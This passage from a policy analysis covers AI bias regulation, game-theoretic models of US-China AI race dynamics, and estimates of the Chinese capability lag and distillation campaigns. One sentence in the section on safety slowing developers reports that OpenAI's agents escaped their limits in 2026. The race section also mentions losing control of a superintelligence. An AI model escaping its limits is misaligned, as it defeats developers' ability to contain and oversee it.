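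Enforcing the statement would also require the government to judge which answers are accurate and which are ideological. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that this would violate the First Amendment and that the statement's vagueness would let officials improperly pressure developers. The FTC would probably reply that it was punishing misleading advertising, not opinions. That reply is convincing if a company made a specific promise, but much less so if the FTC inferred the promise from general marketing. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls this a "fairly aggressive theory" of regulation, although the statement is part of a campaign to reduce regulation.

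### Buying neutral models

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed in July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Arnold & Porter quotes it. Under the order, language models should be truthful and politically neutral, but ideological judgments are allowed if a user requests them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate what developers sell to other customers.

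An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public has good reason to want neutral answers. But the order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no matching example from the right. If officials enforce the order as one-sidedly, a developer could keep its contracts by replacing one slant with another. That would be a mild form of the state influence that CAISI looks for in Chinese models, though an American developer can refuse the contract. Agencies could reduce the risk by publishing their test questions and having people with different politics write the questions and score the answers.

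### Should the law judge results?

The FTC made the fullest official case against judging discrimination by results in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, adopted in August 2026. The agency argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its results by race, which would mean treating some people worse because of their race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the Supreme Court found that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

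The statistics can also be poor. If lenders have no record of borrowers' race, investigators sometimes guess it from surnames and addresses, and the FTC notes that critics fault this method for its high error rates for minorities. Chouldechova's identity also means that a company often can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so if the law doesn't specify which measure counts, a company can satisfy one and face a lawsuit over another.

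The case for judging decisions by their results is stronger for AI than for humans. A court can question a manager about her motives and read her emails, but a model has no motive in the legal sense. Its developer may have meant it to be fair, and its written reasoning may leave out the factor that determined its decision. The FTC says courts are experienced at detecting false excuses for deliberate discrimination, but that experience does not help when a model rejects qualified people because of a proxy that does not predict performance, and nobody intended to discriminate.

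A rule can treat unequal results as a reason to investigate without requiring equal results. Under the three-step test for employment, for example, an employer with a large disparity can still win if its practice is necessary and nobody can offer an equally good alternative. Federal law also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, so a company can't add points for one group. But it can make selection fairer while holding every applicant to the same standard, by removing a useless proxy or choosing the less biased of two equally accurate models.

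The best rule would therefore require companies to test important decision systems for several kinds of disparity, explain large gaps and adopt equally effective alternatives where they exist. It should name the main measure of disparity for each use, so that companies know which one applies to them. Small employers could rely on their vendor's tests if they used the software as the vendor intended.

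### Bias, frontier laws and the race with China

Bias does not fit well into the frontier statutes, which deal with catastrophes such as mass deaths in a single incident. A hiring model that wrongly rejects 100,000 people over five years does a lot of harm, but not of that kind. Its training may also fall far below the statutes' threshold of 10^26 operations, because a simple scoring program can discriminate as effectively as a frontier model. And much of the bias appears only when an employer adds its own data and instructions, after the developer has published its safety report.

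It therefore makes sense to leave bias mostly to civil rights and consumer law. The FRONTIER Act would mostly leave those laws in place. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the act's exceptions for those laws might not hold if a court read "developer" broadly enough to include a company like Workday, which builds the tools its customers use. Political slant falls largely outside both kinds of law. Federal employment law does not generally protect political opinions, so someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can usually only complain, switch to a competitor or show that the company lied about its product.

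FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson linked the accuracy statement to American "global dominance" in AI (FTC, 2026). But the race with China is a weak argument against rules on how AI is used. If an Ohio employer has to test its hiring system for bias, the requirement applies whether the system is built on an American or a Chinese model. The test does not delay a training run at OpenAI or give DeepSeek more chips.

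The argument is stronger when a law makes a developer responsible for everything its customers do. A developer that could not see how thousands of employers used its model might restrict all its answers on hiring, and customers abroad might then choose a less restricted Chinese model. Judge Lin's ruling raises a smaller version of this problem. She let claims under California law proceed for applicants and jobs in other states, so a Californian vendor could face claims that a foreign competitor would avoid. Legislators can address most of this by putting the main duty on the business that makes the decision and holding vendors responsible for the parts they control.

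## Why might competitors cut back on safety even when all of them fear the result?

A rule that delays a training run by three months might affect who builds the most capable model, while a rule about hiring software barely does. Competitors who fear being overtaken may give up safety for speed even if they all dread an accident. Researchers call these incentives race dynamics and study them with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

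### A game between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to regulate their developers or race. If both regulate, they share the benefits of AI, worth 5 to each. If only one races, it wins 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 0. But if at least one country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, which reduces each country's payoff by 90.

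Racing alone is therefore worth 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p, or 10 − 100p. The table gives the average results for the United States, and China's mirror them.

| | China regulates | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States regulates | 5 | −10 − 80p |
| United States races | 10 − 100p | −90p |

If China regulates, the United States does better by racing only while 10 − 100p is more than 5, so regulating becomes better once p exceeds 5%. If China races, the United States faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or regulates. When no catastrophe follows, it gets 0 on average by racing and −10 by regulating, so racing is better at any risk short of certainty.

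At a risk of 2%, if China regulates, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 5 by regulating. If China races, the United States gets −1.8 by racing and −11.6 by regulating. Racing is better in both cases. China reasons the same way, so both countries race and each gets −1.8, when each would have got 5 if both had regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people usually present the race argument in this form.

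At a risk of 10%, if China regulates, the United States gets 0 from racing and 5 from regulating, so it would rather regulate too. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both regulate and get 5 each, and in the other, both race and get −9 each.

The difference matters a great deal for policy. Below 5%, each country would break an agreement even if it were certain the other was keeping it, so the agreement would need penalties large enough to change the payoffs. Above 5%, neither country wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word. Each mainly needs confidence in the other. If q is the probability that China regulates, the United States does better by regulating when

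q > (10 − 10p) / (5 + 90p)

If Washington puts the risk from racing at 10%, it must be at least 64% confident that China will hold back before it does so itself. At a risk of 20%, it needs to be only 35% confident. But mutual restraint requires both governments to be worried enough. If Washington put the risk at 10% and Beijing put it at 2%, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington's best response would be to race too.

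*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a more general model with a similar threshold. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, the other receives B, and hurried development reduces both payoffs by c. Two careful countries each have a 50% chance of being first, but a careful country facing a hurried one has a smaller chance, x. A country that hurries alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they can cooperate. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the threshold is c = 2.4.

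In the formula, cooperation is easier when second place is worth more, haste brings a smaller advantage, or an accident would do more harm. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly while they earn money from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and careful development pays better in the meantime, the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement even where a single choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma.

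### How teams talk themselves out of safety

Real developers can also cut back on safety a little at a time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this gradual decline. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

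Suppose each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, and it loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, so in this example the probability of disaster is 80%.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

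Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning safely is worth s, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The total gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n.

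Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss. That happens when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the answer is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but cutting a corner gives it the same advantage as before.

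The next table shows the results of this formula and the paper's two others, one for teams that know only their own capability and one for teams that know everyone's. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
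| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for AI, so these percentages are useful only for comparison. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in all three conditions, though by much less when each team knows only its own capability. Information about capabilities increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. It gives a team that learns it is weak a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind a reason to cut safety. The leader has reason to be careful only if its lead is large compared with its enmity.

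### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

That result would make public rankings of American and Chinese models dangerous if it held generally, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same model. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance counts. A country that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

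When the model allows luck to affect who wins, the race is usually safer if countries know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, and those that discover they are close cut back less on safety because a little extra speed no longer guarantees victory. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness, the degree to which speed rather than luck determines the winner, is high (above about 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot).

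The paper's historical cases fit its reasoning less well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. On the paper's reasoning, discovering such a large gap should have calmed the race, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The case is good evidence that a mistaken fear can start a race, but it gives little reason to think that correcting the mistake will stop one.

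A large lead may not be safe either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A country that dreads losing has little reason to be careful if it can avoid losing only by taking a large risk.

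In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last choice, so unsafe choices could spread from one player to the other. Governments may not behave like participants in an experiment, but the result makes it harder to assume that an American lead alone would make China more cautious.

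In a model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it matters whether a firm can tell if its rival is keeping a promise, which is different from knowing how strong the rival is. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed, g. If the better AI model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by developing no faster than safety research allows.

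The outcome depends on how often disasters would occur in a race. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint from level positions is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

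With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger because a racing firm gains less of an advantage over a firm that waits.

Restraint is harder if firms can hide their newest models. A firm that secretly races for a year before releasing anything has a year's lead when its rival finds out. In the middle range, firms will keep to an agreed pace only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Requiring firms to report internal models to a regulator could help, since the regulator could confirm that each firm was keeping to the agreed pace without telling its rivals how the models work.

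### What if there is no single prize?

The two-country game has a finish line, but in reality a country that reaches some level of AI second can still use it, and both countries keep developing afterwards. Abraham and colleagues allow for part of this by giving the second country a positive payoff. They add that a follower may have an advantage if it can benefit from the leader's work, which distillation makes plausible.

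Whether competitors cut back on safety depends heavily on the size of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. It assumes that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally strong countries with little uncertainty about how capability leads to victory. Each figure shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning, before a country prefers to pause.

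| | If the rival also pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A country that expects to share in a rival's success has much less reason to gamble. The second column also shows that regulating alone can be worthwhile, which it never was in the simple game. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the country behind races to overtake it. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers, so the formulas are more useful than the paper's conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume.

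Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage unless progress were extremely sudden. If AI improved a country's forces gradually, its rivals would have time to keep up or interfere. A sudden leap could give the first country a decisive advantage, but it would also leave almost no time to develop ways to control the AI, so a greater advantage would come with greater danger. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes a huge advantage and a small risk, but it is weaker against a more modest fear, such as a rival with a one-year lead in cyberattacks, which could do serious damage without deciding a war.

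### Does safety only slow a developer down?

In most of these models, safety work slows the developer and brings it no advantage until the end. But in 2026 OpenAI twice paused training after its agents escaped their limits, so better monitoring might have saved it time. Similarly, Abraham and colleagues suggest that small accidents could provoke a public backlash that slows the careless country.

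The risk also need not fall on everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that a setback hurts only the player that ignored safety. This makes caution more attractive, because a careful competitor can overtake a careless one that has an accident. The right assumption depends on the danger. The Hugging Face attack hurt both the developer and outsiders, while an engineered pandemic would hurt every country.

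Countries also have options between regulating and racing. Suppose both countries are racing, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and each has an expected payoff of −9. The United States then adopts a modest rule that lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 45% and the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Its average payoff without a catastrophe is now −1, so its overall expected payoff is 0.92 × (−1) − 0.08 × 90, or about −8.1. That is better than −9, so the rule is worth adopting even though China has done nothing in return.

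That example shows the clearest weakness in using a prisoner's dilemma to argue against all regulation. The dilemma shows that a country should not give up the race alone, but it has very little bearing on a rule that delays it by a few weeks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. If so, the risk, p, depends partly on the speed of development, and two governments would lower it by slowing down together.

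### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race is itself risky because it encourages people to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

The two-country game shows how rhetoric could lead to a race. At a risk of 10%, the United States should regulate if it is more than 64% confident that China will. If U.S. officials start at 70% and years of speeches about a ruthless rival reduce their confidence to 50%, racing becomes their better choice. China's officials then see the United States racing, and their confidence falls too. Both countries end up in a race they could have avoided, even though neither's interests have changed.

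Rhetoric can change whether countries race only in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If the risk is below 5%, the countries would race even if they spoke warmly of each other. The critics' argument about rhetoric therefore depends on a judgment about how large the risk is.

Katzke and Futerman think the danger is easily high enough. They accept the assumptions that lead people to favour a race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that a rival would then have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also be just as deadly to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy.

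They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for restraint by both, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that the other will too, so an agreement could work even with far from perfect monitoring. This result depends mainly on how much more mutual restraint is worth than winning alone. A government that valued winning alone at 12 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

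Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems doubtful as long as companies train their most capable models for ordinary customers.

One reply to these critics is that the rivalry is real, whatever anyone calls it. The United States and China compete over much more than AI, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that this wider competition will intensify the race. A congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If China does race, the United States' payoff in the game at a 10% risk is −18 if it wrongly trusts China and −9 if it races too.

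Excessive suspicion can do just as much harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Governments therefore need accurate information about what their rivals are doing more than friendlier or tougher language.

### The race at home and the race abroad

Treating each country as a single player leaves out the race between developers within it. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their developers, but no American statute lets a president set the pace of OpenAI's or Google's research. Roussel and colleagues note that politicians also play other games, such as trying to win the next election. The number of players could grow too. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though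 few could have afforded to train a frontier model.

If every Chinese developer closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing for customers, investors and staff. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, and many of its competitors are American. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield see this as a collective action problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains their view that every company ends up spending less on safety than it would like, while its position relative to the others hardly changes.

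More competitors can make the problem worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This result conflicts with competition policy, which usually treats having more firms as good for the public.

Companies also have less to lose than countries. In the two-country game, a catastrophe means a loss of 90, and regulating becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint once the risk reaches 5%. If two firms face the same prizes but each counts only its own losses, which come to 20, the threshold rises to 5/(10 + 20), or about 17%. At a risk of 10%, two governments would be in an assurance game, but their companies would still be in a prisoner's dilemma and would keep racing at a level of danger that their own governments considered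 too high.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can hold back from racing without government help if they would lose enough in a disaster. But a firm that owes its investors a return within a few years will give little weight to a distant disaster, and in their model impatience makes racing more likely.

A federal law that bound every American developer could stop them from racing each other to cut corners. Armstrong's formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. With μ and e both equal to 1, six independent teams produce a disaster risk of 83%. If the law made the five American teams behave like one, only two competitors would remain, and the risk would be 50%.

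The remaining risk comes from the race with China, which Congress cannot end by statute but might influence. Beijing might trust a binding American law more than a promise, because Washington could not abandon the law overnight. In an assurance game, that extra confidence might be enough to make restraint worthwhile. But if Beijing intended to race anyway, the law would constrain only the United States.

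Congress could limit that danger by immediately adopting rules that would slow American developers only a little, such as tests, security requirements and incident reports. These may be worth having whatever China does. Congress could delay limits on the pace of development until China had accepted comparable limits and the United States could check them. That would be a version of the conditional commitment that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which one country binds itself to cooperate if the other does. It would give China a reason to agree without requiring the United States to stop first.

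## How far behind are Chinese developers, and what keeps them close?

Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

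Estimates from 2026 vary with the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on narrow hacking tasks. They did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The American testing unit CAISI ran a broader set of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

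In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. Using Epoch's method, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, compared the length of the tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete. It found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

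| Comparison | Date | Estimate by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models on Epoch's index | Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks in five fields | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, narrow cyber tasks | By July 2026 | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
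| Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, preliminary score | July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public statement | Quoted in November 2026 | David Sacks | 6–9 months |

The gap may have grown since September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter American rules and defences could widen the gap to up to nine months. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

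### Turning test scores into months

CAISI treats models like students taking the same exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

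The next step is to estimate when American models reached the Chinese model's score. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, a new one scores 156 in April, and a Chinese model scores 154 in September. The Chinese score falls between the two American scores, so the gap is somewhere between five months, counting from April, and eight, counting from January. A straight line between the American scores reaches 154 two-thirds of the way from January to April, in March, which gives a gap of six months.

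Analysts can also fit a trend line through many models, which gives a steadier estimate but can hide a sudden advance. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of about 5.3 months using the nearest American models and 6.1 months using the trend lines. These estimates are less precise than the decimals suggest, because the 90% range for Kimi K3's preliminary score ran from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models gain 14.3 points a year by scaling01's estimate, so that range alone covers more than three and a half months of progress.

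All these figures are backward-looking. To know when China will have a particular dangerous capability, a government needs a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level, and that time can be much longer than the measured lag. Scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release in April 2026. The 90% range is about nine to 14 months, if the estimated score for Mythos is right.

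### Why the same model can look two months behind or eight

V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's results differ from CAISI's mostly because the two used different benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and a developer cannot train for questions it has never seen. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone with enough chips can repeat the public tests.

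Kimi K3 caused a similar dispute. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. On the very hard problems in FrontierMath, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at hacking. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire puts that gap at about six months. Moonshot had therefore caught up in some kinds of coding, which matters commercially, but not in the skills that worry security officials most.

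Release dates also distort the comparison. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is one writer's judgment, but the American lead is probably longer than release dates suggest.

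Because most leading Chinese models have open weights, people often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI puts the open-closed gap at four months on average since January 2026. This measure leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, and would count an American open-weight model if one became the leading open model. A high score also doesn't mean that many people can run the model. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3, for example, lists 64 or more specialised chips.

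### How much more compute does America have?

Published estimates of America's compute advantage over China range from fourfold to 50-fold, mostly because they compare different things. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* compares the two countries' total compute, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares the compute of each country's leading developers.

| Ratio | What it counts |
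|---|---|
| About 4 to 1 | Companies' spending on AI chips in 2025 (AI Futures Project) |
| About 5 to 1 | All AI compute in each country (AI Futures Project) |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute available to the leading developers, including what Chinese ones rent abroad (IFP) |
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces (80,000 Hours) |

Ratios of about seven to one and ten to one also appear in the debate, and a rough calculation shows how the lower one could arise. AI Futures Project estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies also spend four times as much, they get 6.4 times as much new compute.

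The national ratio is lower than the ratio between leading developers because each country's chips also serve smaller companies and other purposes. If those ratios are five to one and 16 to one, leading American developers have about three times as large a share of their country's compute as leading Chinese developers have of theirs. The production ratio is the highest because it leaves out China's imports. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027.

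The ratio between leading developers is the most useful for explaining the gap between the best models. The national ratio matters more for how widely a country can use the AI it has.

### Talent, electricity and data

More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them are staying there. But many of the best still work in America. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese developers pay researchers roughly an eighth as much as American developers do and give them fewer chips for experiments.

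China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person. The per-person comparison is weak, because a data centre needs a large supply of power in one place. Qian argues more convincingly that electricity cannot replace missing chips. Cheap power does, however, let China run less efficient chips, so it would become an advantage if China could make enough of them.

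Data is probably the weakest of China's supposed advantages. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep outside developers from collecting their data. Progress also depends less on raw text than it used to. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training will use 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Those stages need specialised tasks and examples, which surveillance footage does not supply.

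### The Institute for Progress estimate

With a sixteenth of the compute, Chinese developers ought to be further behind than they are. IFP's explanation, as ChinaTalk describes it, has three steps:

1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones.
2. Going by how abilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
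3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the lead, which leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI measures.

Sixteen is two doubled three times, or four doublings from equality. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and the lead for any ratio R is

lead = 3.25 × log₂(R)

On this scale, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

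The formula also shows how heavily the estimate depends on the first step. At a ratio of ten to one, the expected lead is 10.8 months, and distillation has to account for only about four of them. At five to one, the expected lead is 7.5 months, which is close to the measured gap even if distillation contributes nothing. IFP has good reason to compare leading developers instead of countries, but an error in that comparison would directly change its figure for distillation.

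The evidence for the third step is thin. IFP relied partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek could supply the large model's full reasoning, and the small model started far behind. A strong model trained on a rival's answers without the reasoning may gain much less.

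Other kinds of borrowing could also explain part of the 6.5 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, job changes and published clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several developers followed with similar models. A company that waits can also buy training data for less. ChinaTalk thinks China gains these advantages in addition to those from distillation, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any American help.

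Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate is similar to the previous one, but both may draw on the same scarce evidence.

### The copying campaigns

Distillation is often legitimate. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI sells tools for it. American companies object to rivals that collect their models' answers in bulk without permission.

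In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Toner (2026) told the Senate. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on coding by AI agents. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and said that Xiaomi had harvested customers' coding sessions.

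Anthropic took these counts from its own records. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Still, its defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests it sees the problem as more than a lobbying point. OpenAI and Google have reported campaigns too, and the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data it took illicitly from American developers. Anthropic has attributed the closeness of Chinese models to talent and gaps in the controls as well as distillation.

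Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers, which it does not name, reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. A memo from Fudan University (2026) instead argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. Neither response addresses Anthropic's figures in detail.

The most revealing statement came from ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, who told staff in July not to use other companies' models for distillation. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites another report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of this decision, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

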